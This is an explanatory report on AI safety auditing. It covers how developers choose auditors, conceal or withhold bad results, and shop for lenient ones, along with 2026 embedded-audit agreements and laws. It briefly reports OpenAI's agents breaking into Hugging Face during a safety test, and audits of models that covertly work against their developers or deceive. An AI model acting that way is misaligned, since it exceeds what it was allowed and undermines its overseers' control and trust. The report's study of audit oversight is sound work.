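# Competition among AI safety auditors and developers' incentives to withhold unfavourable results

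## What is bought in a safety audit, and how a bad result can be withheld

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation examines an AI model, or the company that built it, to assess how much harm the model could do and whether the company's precautions work. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Such audits are new, and the company being audited usually chooses its auditor, negotiates the terms and influences what the public later reads. This gives it several ways to withhold an unfavourable result. How far it wants to use them may depend on the market for auditors: how many it could hire, what changing auditors would cost, and how much a bad reputation harms an auditor.

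In a safety audit, an outside organisation (the auditor) examines a model built by a company (the developer). In the simplest arrangement the developer pays the auditor, though a donor or a government can pay instead. Regulators, businesses that buy access to the model, insurers, investors and the general public rely on the result without taking part in the audit. They cannot inspect the developer's records or the inner workings of the model, so they need someone who can.

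The developer buys both knowledge and a credential. The knowledge is useful because a fault that an auditor finds before release usually costs less than one that a criminal finds afterwards. Brundage and colleagues expect the credential to help the developer win government contracts, reassure corporate customers and obtain insurance. A bad result still gives the developer useful knowledge, but it is worthless or even harmful as a credential.

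### Kinds of audit

Safety audits vary widely in depth. The simplest is a model test, in which the auditor might give the model a series of hacking problems and record how many it solves. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the product made by adding an interface, data pipelines and safety filters to the model. One model can underlie many systems with different risks, so a good result on a model test does not establish that a given product is safe.

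In a compliance review, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the developer will look for and the precautions each one requires. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes the internal work under such frameworks as an assessment of what the model can do, followed by an assessment of the safeguards. The first function it lists for outsiders is to confirm how the developer carried out that work. A developer with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review.

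A full audit adds access to non-public information, such as training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade these audits in four assurance levels, which differ partly in how much dishonesty the auditor could detect. At level 1, the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. This takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000 on their very loose estimate. Level 2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, which should expose a developer that reported only its favourable results, but not one that hid a whole training run. Level 3 requires years of continuous access and should catch most concealment. Level 4 should catch deliberate deception by a party with ample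 resources. Both could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of early pilots at level 1 and judged level 4 infeasible.

In notes from 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead separates generating facts, such as by having hired attackers break a safeguard, from analysing evidence, such as by having a reviewer judge what the known facts imply about risk. He thinks the two require different skills and need not be done by the same organisation, and he criticises *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other papers, for conflating them. He also expects developers to report most of the relevant facts themselves, which leaves the analyst relying on what the developer chooses to share.

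He also distinguishes reports by whether their conclusions rest on facts they leave out. He calls relying on omitted facts "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as a criticism. The auditor reads secret material and tells outsiders only that things look acceptable. The secrets may be the developer's or the auditor's own, such as test questions that would lose their value if developers could train a model on them. Either way, the reader has little besides the auditor's reputation by which to judge the conclusion.

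Shlegeris also asks what an auditor should conclude when a developer refuses access. If the auditor makes its best guess, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly gains by staying silent. If the auditor lowers the score for silence, that gain disappears, but the score no longer reflects what the auditor believes and the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of developers' safety practices, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, which made the scorecard less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a developer refuses access without adequate justification.

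Shlegeris thinks that results which let readers rank developers put more pressure on developers to behave well, but also give them more to lose by sharing secrets with the auditor. He classifies the Frontier Risk Report from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as deliberately very hard to use for such rankings. He also asks whether an auditor is judging present risk or a developer's preparedness for later risk. Present risk may stay trivial until shortly before it becomes severe, while judgments of preparedness depend on contested forecasts, which presumably leave an auditor more room to be lenient.

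### From the choice of auditor to publication

The developer decides whether to have an audit. Participation was voluntary in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the next section covers what the law has required since. A developer can hire nobody, or hire an auditor known for asking narrow questions. It also chooses the timing. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers may engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge which times and depths those are.

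The two sides then negotiate a contract, which is almost always confidential and ad hoc, so regulators and the public rarely see its terms on scope, access and publication. Those terms can prevent a bad result from being found or published. The agreed scope may leave out the risk in question, or the developer may reserve the right to approve whatever the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements, and that a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of auditors, bars payment that depends on the result. As they point out, an auditor under such a rule still has an incentive to report favourably if it expects future work or access to depend on doing so.

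Most auditors have the same access as an ordinary customer, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Those who get access before release rarely get it more than a few weeks ahead. A developer also runs many models at once, including internal research models and versions for particular customers, so an audit can show that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier model goes unexamined. Developers often have honest reasons for secrecy, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model, but an outsider cannot easily tell those reasons from a wish to hide something.

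Some findings are lost during testing without anyone intending it. Auditors can send only a limited number of queries, and developers sometimes update a model partway through, which invalidates earlier results. Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because the model may be capable of worse than the auditor observes. A developer could also spoil the test by training the model on the auditor's questions, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't.

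The auditor then drafts its report. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to have a chance to correct errors and add context, with its objections on record. The developer can also use this exchange to press for milder wording. The developer may fix a fault before publication, which is good for safety, but if the report describes only the fixed model, outsiders will not learn how the precautions first failed.

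Publication is the last stage at which a bad result can be withheld. Outsiders mostly learn of audits from system cards, the documents that developers issue with new models. These often give little detail about an auditor's methods and sometimes omit its name. Brundage and colleagues write that a reader can rarely tell from public information "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". They propose giving the full report to the developer's board, and in some cases to regulators, and letting the developer publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair.

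### Five ways to lose a bad result

The losses along this path fall under five terms. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment from the auditor | The developer keeps information, access or staff away from the auditor, who never makes the finding. | A developer offers its public chatbot for testing and does not mention an internal model with fewer safeguards. |
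| Withholding of results | The auditor makes the finding, and the developer keeps it from regulators, customers or the public. | An auditor finds that a model gives usable help with a toxin, and the developer invokes its contract to block the report. |
| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the favourable results from a larger set and leaves out the rest. | A developer commissions six tests and describes the four reassuring ones in its system card. |
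| Audit shopping | The developer chooses or changes auditors in order to get a more favourable result. | After a critical report, a developer gives the next model to an auditor with a lower bar. |
| Leniency | The auditor reports a better result than its evidence supports, to win or keep a client. | An auditor writes "low risk" when its tests were too short to show that. |

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A rule requiring developers to publish every audit report would stop them from withholding unfavourable findings, but it would give them more reason to prevent auditors from making those findings.

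Of the ways to withhold a bad result, only leniency is the auditor's own act, and it becomes more tempting the more the auditor depends on the client. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, received about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. A reader of Shlegeris's notes raised the same case as a warning to AI auditors. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position because it could survive losing its official relationships with developers.

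### Whether more auditors would help

Competition among auditors could make a developer more or less likely to disclose unfavourable results. An auditor that has been shown everything may use what it learned to demand further tests, costlier safeguards or higher fees next time. A developer that foresees this has reason to withhold information now, which economists call the ratchet effect. If the developer can switch to a rival, an auditor that exploits disclosure loses the client, so disclosure becomes safer. This works only if the harsher terms come from the auditor, not from a regulator to which every auditor reports.

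The opposing argument is that the same freedom to leave lets the developer shop for the most favourable verdict and gives an auditor that fears losing a client a motive to be lenient. Both arguments could hold at once, since the first concerns what the auditor learns and the second what it reports. In a market with many auditors, they might then be well informed but write uninformative reports.

People in AI circles raised the pessimistic argument early. *AI Evaluations*, a topic index on the online forum LessWrong, lists a question by Ryan Kidd dated 25 February 2023, "Would more model evals teams be good?" ("Evals" are evaluations, or tests.) Kidd had in mind teams like ARC Evals (later METR), which worked with Anthropic and OpenAI and thought it might one day offer certification. He asked whether more lenient teams would win a larger share of the market if a government required companies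 to get a certificate before training or deploying certain models. He also described a better case, in which companies want to find faults because failures hurt their share price, and teams compete to find them. Even then, he warned, the easiest faults to find may not be the catastrophic ones.

One respondent found the race to the bottom plausible and pointed to *How evals might (or might not) prevent catastrophic risks from AI*, which the forum user Orpheus16 had posted eighteen days earlier. That post gave about a 10% chance that strict tests would lose out to a much less demanding standard, though it called its probabilities wild guesses. In its scenario, developers adopt the standards of a consulting group with experience in other sectors, then feel they have done enough. The respondent said others seemed confident this would not happen, perhaps because developers cared about catastrophe,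 had good relations with the people designing the tests, and had few groups to choose from. These are weak grounds for confidence in a competitive market, because good relations can produce leniency and having few groups to choose from means there is little competition.

Another respondent defended competition, arguing that a single testing organisation would be unstable, that nobody had a way to bring one about, and that several teams would develop better methods. The task was then to design incentives that made their rivalry useful. One proposed design was to send auditors a stream of models, some with planted faults, without telling them which ones. Its proposer conceded that this could be very expensive, that news of a real model might leak, and that someone might deploy a faulty one. Another was to make the auditor an insurer that pays the developer a large sum if it misses a fault.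 The sum would have to stay well below the developer's own loss from the failure, or the developer might profit when the auditor missed a fault. No payment would help after a catastrophe that left nobody to collect it.

The exchange covered leniency and the quality of tests, but not what developers would tell their auditors. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* also lists "structural incentives favouring less helpful evals" among four threats to the role of such tests in AI policy.

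### Market structure and the evidence on it

Both arguments are affected by the number of auditors, switching cost and reputation. The number of auditors means how many a developer could in practice hire for a given job. This may be far fewer than the number in business, because an auditor of biological risk can't replace one that tests hacking. Switching cost is what the developer loses in money, time and security by moving to another auditor. A new auditor has to learn the developer's systems, and each additional organisation with access to secrets could leak them. Reputation is the value to an auditor of being believed. It discourages auditors from being lenient only if outsiders can eventually tell a careful audit from a careless one, which is difficult when contracts are confidential and auditors are unnamed.

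Direct evidence from AI is thin. The audits are few and recent, the contracts are mostly secret, and researchers cannot count the findings that developers have hidden. The AI record can show how particular results reached the public, but it offers little evidence of what would have happened if there had been more auditors or if developers could have switched between them more easily. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which each argument holds, and laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the theory predicts. Field evidence has to come from labour contracts, pollution audits, credit ratings, vehicle inspection and company accounts, where researchers can sometimes check a reported result against a second measurement or a later default, and where the rules or the number of firms have changed during the period studied. Those markets differ from AI auditing in important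 ways. For example, a garage that inspects cars has thousands of customers and can afford to lose one, whereas an auditor of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients.

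## The AI auditing market in 2026: who audits, who pays and what the law requires

Few organisations can test a frontier model, and fewer get enough access to do it thoroughly. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed auditors. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, he estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

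### The auditors and their clients

METR is probably the best-known auditor. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff (CNBC, 2026), but its funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, whereas it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since commitments may cover several years of spending.

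METR began with informal pilots for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which gave it some non-public access and free computing power, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It has since published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 and reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate.

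Most other auditors specialise. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and has done much of this work with OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology and works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also names Redwood Research as one of its existing safety collaborators.

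Among the commercial firms, Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It mainly measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries, so it is a doubtful substitute for METR or Apollo. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a more direct rival. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages $200 million a year from each, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months.

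The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both bodies as outside testers, along with METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs. It gave testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

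When OpenAI engaged four of these auditors in November 2026, it gave each a separate subject, so none could check another's answer. A developer can therefore have several auditors without any of them competing on the same question. OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers in nearly all the auditing arrangements for which any details are public, and an auditor that damages its relationship with one of them has few other potential clients.

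### What a new auditor needs before it can start

A developer can easily change auditors if the auditor only sends prompts to a public model, but switching gets harder as the auditor's access deepens. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), auditors by default get models intended for the public. Some tests need deeper access, such as to a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, or to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI requires strict security measures for such access.

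Under the late-2026 arrangements that give auditors deeper access, they work on the developer's premises and use its equipment. OpenAI also vets each person Transluce sends, checking security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers have some reason to be careful, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes that no sensitive information got out.

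Confidentiality terms can also make it harder to change auditors. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat the auditor's work product and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information, so a departing auditor could not give its findings to its successor without OpenAI's permission. Without those findings, the successor would have to start again. That is expensive for a developer that wants a good audit, but it could help one with something to hide, because the new auditor would not know what the first had learned.

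The developer also has to do engineering work to keep an unreleased model running behind access controls while its own staff are still changing the systems around it. Some experiments are hard for an outsider to repeat. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst a criminal could do with it. It asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks instead of repeating the experiment, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major developers had the infrastructure to run it.

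Trust takes longer to build. METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports for about a year before Anthropic gave it access similar to an employee's. One of those reviews, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A new auditor would not have that history. OpenAI took about nine weeks to get from promising deep access to signed agreements, even though two of the four auditors had already tested its models. Some of that time presumably went to negotiating terms, so the technical preparation took less time than that.

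These costs protect an existing auditor less than they would in most markets, because an AI developer with no legal duty to be audited can let the contract lapse and hire nobody. A company that must file audited accounts, by contrast, has to replace an auditor it dismisses.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside auditors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment does not depend on an audit's result. METR refuses fees and, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Transluce is taking no payment for its 2026 work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks.

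An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on developers in other ways. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of developers' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff and collaborators on the project in question also had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some developers' employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence over its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

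By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, citing the urgency of the task, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies under a separate business relationship. A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing the audit work, but it might be more reluctant to endanger this other business. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron, which also paid it consulting fees.

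On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the independence of such auditors. One of its minimum conditions was that an auditor have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears to fail that condition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's own criteria, which include holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet those, so whether it qualifies as independent depends largely on whether the rule prohibits dependence or any commercial tie.

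### The power of voluntary access

Most auditors are limited mainly by access to models, which developers grant by choice. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that as a result "you have to stay on their good side." In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), he attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence on developers. Some testers had only days where they used to have weeks. Others shared a single connection to the model, with a cap on queries, so they could not run large tests in the time they had.

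Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said auditors had told her they had to be careful because they wanted developers to let them back in. She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

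These remarks show that people close to the work expect auditors to face repercussions for voicing criticism, even when the auditor is a nonprofit that takes no fees. None of the remarks identifies a finding that an auditor softened.

When SecureBio bargained with OpenAI over a test of the Astra model, the two agreed on five business days before release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment. It ended up with only four days. SecureBio publicly disclosed this under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions, which includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. Several auditors have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. It lets readers see that a test was rushed, but it gives auditors no way to get more time.

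Developers can also restrict what their employees tell auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside auditors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was still committed to working with outside auditors. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who saw them may now tell auditors less.

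### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promised to place outside auditors inside his company. Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise of "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would have continuing access instead of a short test before release. At the end of the month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord on "Super Intelligence" and pledged, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

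Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what auditors could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. OpenAI had already published its own principles for outside assessments in September, one of which gives the developer time to fix any problems found before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

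Anthropic reached an agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic is building three tiers of access for auditors. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, including Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out those two organisations' terms.

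| Auditor and developer | What the auditor examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | Its findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. | Only what Anthropic approves. |
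| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, using a handful of models. | Its findings on released models, subject to redactions, but nothing on internal-only models. |
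| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. | Findings, subject to OpenAI's rules on disclosure. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training. | Some lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. |

The contracts differ most in how they treat a bad result the auditor has already found. METR's agreement with Anthropic makes such a result hard to withhold. In November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its model development. The report alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Auditors in Anthropic's lowest tier have no such protection. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader access and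 publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has something to gain if that review goes smoothly.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest gap in disclosure. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish its findings on that model. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bad result about an internal model would therefore reach the committee but not regulators or the public, unless someone else passed it on.

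OpenAI's agreements also give it more room to conceal information from the auditors. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce will report which ones OpenAI declined. The agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and Apollo's auditors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help auditors find their blind spots, but noted that no auditor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded audits and that it expects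 to deepen the relationships over time.

Two other criticisms concern what the auditors were asked to examine. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of auditors but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. However good the auditors are, pilots of six weeks and four months fall well short of level 3 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

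Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over their agreement almost at once. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised and had narrowed the audit to one part of a model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI first planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's claim that the auditors have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have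 to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

The dispute suggests how an auditor can resist. Apollo could not compel OpenAI to open its records, and leaving would have ended the access it had. But it had secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and it used its standing with outsiders to press for more access. That tactic depends on outsiders caring what Apollo thinks. It may also harm Apollo, since Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI regards public complaint during negotiations as a breach of good relations.

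### What the law requires

Almost all of this depends on the companies' consent. The White House accord is voluntary and one page long, and it lets each company choose its auditor. CNBC notes that the public commitments made in September did not specify how auditors would be paid, how much access they would have or to whom they would report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. This suggests a company can satisfy the accord with a few short pilots on subjects it has agreed to.

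California has gone further in regulating auditors than in requiring developers to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, provides for standards governing "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would employ auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry could make poor auditors easier to identify, and standards could limit how lenient auditors can be, but neither measure by itself gives auditors access to developers. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require the most powerful developers to admit embedded auditors, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Until the state decides those questions, developers keep most of their control over who audits them, who pays and which findings are published.

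In most places, no law requires outside audits of AI models. SB 315 in Illinois is an exception, which NPR overlooked when it wrote in the autumn that no such law existed. At the federal level, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Independent verification organisations are central to the bill. It draws on a scheme from Fathom, under which the government licenses private auditors to check whether companies meet safety criteria. The bill had not passed by the autumn, when Representative Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote. OpenAI supports the provision on verification organisations and has said it would prefer federal requirements to state ones.

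Freedman argues that without licensing, auditors who depend on the large developers for revenue would "start rubber-stamping stuff". If the government can revoke an auditor's licence, the auditor has a reason not to be lenient. Licensing would do less to improve auditors' access unless the law also required developers to open their records.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside audits, though with exceptions. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must test them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders test a model for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and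 failed to find a qualified auditor. Signatories choose the auditor and explain the choice to the EU's AI Office. They also send the office any available outside reports, as far as confidentiality allows, but the public may see only a summary.

The second exception makes the European duty depend on the number of qualified auditors. If there are few, a developer that has searched in good time can more easily claim to have found none. New auditors would make that claim harder to defend, even if they never undercut the existing ones. In this respect, more auditors would mean more testing, even if competition affected the tone of their reports.

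Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an audit serves only to meet a legal requirement. Auditors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need to change anything inside the company. Bauer-Kahan, however, argues that strong requirements can prevent tests that exist only to reassure the public. Both may be right about different laws, since a company can easily satisfy a requirement to hold an audit with a shallow one, but would find it harder to evade a requirement to open particular records.

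Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in other industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Their reasons were that the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to check. They thought private auditors under public oversight could more efficiently handle governance and security reviews, and tests that only send inputs to a model. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for their share of the work.

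A public auditor does not need a developer's fees, and if the law gives it sole authority, the developer cannot switch to a more lenient rival. It may still need the developer's goodwill to get access. OpenAI's agreements with the British and American institutes are voluntary, so those institutes depend on its cooperation much as METR and Apollo do. A developer might also be more guarded with a public body than with a private one, because the information it shares could become the basis for stricter rules.

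## How AI test results have been selectively reported

The best-measured case of selective reporting in AI comes from a chatbot ranking, not a safety audit. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. The votes show which answers people prefer and almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous. But developers care a great deal about their rank, and for a time some could see their scores before deciding which to publish.

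### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had an unannounced policy of letting a few developers test several unreleased variants of a model in private, then publish only the score of the variant they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one and academic laboratories had none, so Singh and colleagues suspected that only some providers knew they could test privately.

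Private testing helps a developer partly because scores are noisy, and the best of several tends to overstate the model's ability. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work, without telling the site's operators they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the gap was luck, but a developer could have kept only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

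The estimates for larger numbers of variants are much less reliable. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, although testing more variants should never reduce the gain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure, saying that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants. They showed that Meta had many chances to pick a favourable score, but not how much it gained by doing so.

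LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, a rule it adopted to stop developers from reporting their highest test score. According to The Decoder, it disputed that submitting many variants automatically gives an advantage. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this reply misses the main point, because a developer that sees the scores first can release whichever variant did best. Some of this selection is harmless, because when the variants really differ, the top scorer is probably a somewhat better model, and users get that model. If the variants are identical, though, the whole gain in score comes from chance.

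Cohere competes with the developers that benefited, and Singh and colleagues disclose that they began the study after noticing that the site showed their own model less often than others. The evidence of private testing is still strong, and LMArena defended the practice.

The implications for safety audits are less clear. A developer could similarly test several combinations of model and safeguards and publish only the most reassuring result. However, an auditor with a few days and a limited number of queries could hardly test 27 variants, so the developer would have fewer results to choose from. The case is also weak evidence that rivalry among testers causes selective reporting. Chatbot Arena was the dominant leaderboard of its kind, yet Singh and colleagues suspect that some of its faults accumulated through concessions to large providers, which suggests that a tester without close rivals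 may still favour the companies whose models it needs.

### What safety reports leave out

For safety tests, the evidence comes mostly from gaps in what developers and auditors publish. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested models both before and after mitigation, that their methods were not standardised and that the results were often too vague to inform policy. Mitigations are measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A test before mitigation indicates what the model could do for someone who gets around those measures, and a test afterwards indicates what an ordinary user could get from it.

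Either test alone can mislead. A model that refuses every question about pathogens looks safe in the second test, even if it would be very useful to a criminal who got past the refusals. But the gaps that Bowen and colleagues describe are not necessarily withheld results, since a developer that publishes only one of the two tests may never have run the other. Theirs is also a position paper in favour of mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies.

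*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, for how fully they supplied the context a reader needs. Each item earned 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one, and the average was 0.86. The reports scored fairly well on the tests' limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25), badly on the auditor's access and resources (0.35), and worst on what the paper calls integrity (0.15), meaning how the developer chose the auditor and who paid.

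Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about selection or payment. Many of the 20 were developers' own papers and system cards, but the seventeen also included all seven reports by auditors (METR, Apollo and government institutes). Staufer and colleagues graded only the reporting, so a report stating that there had been no review, and justifying this, would have earned full marks on that item. A low score therefore does not show that a test was bad, but it does mean that readers could not judge whether the auditor had a motive to be lenient.

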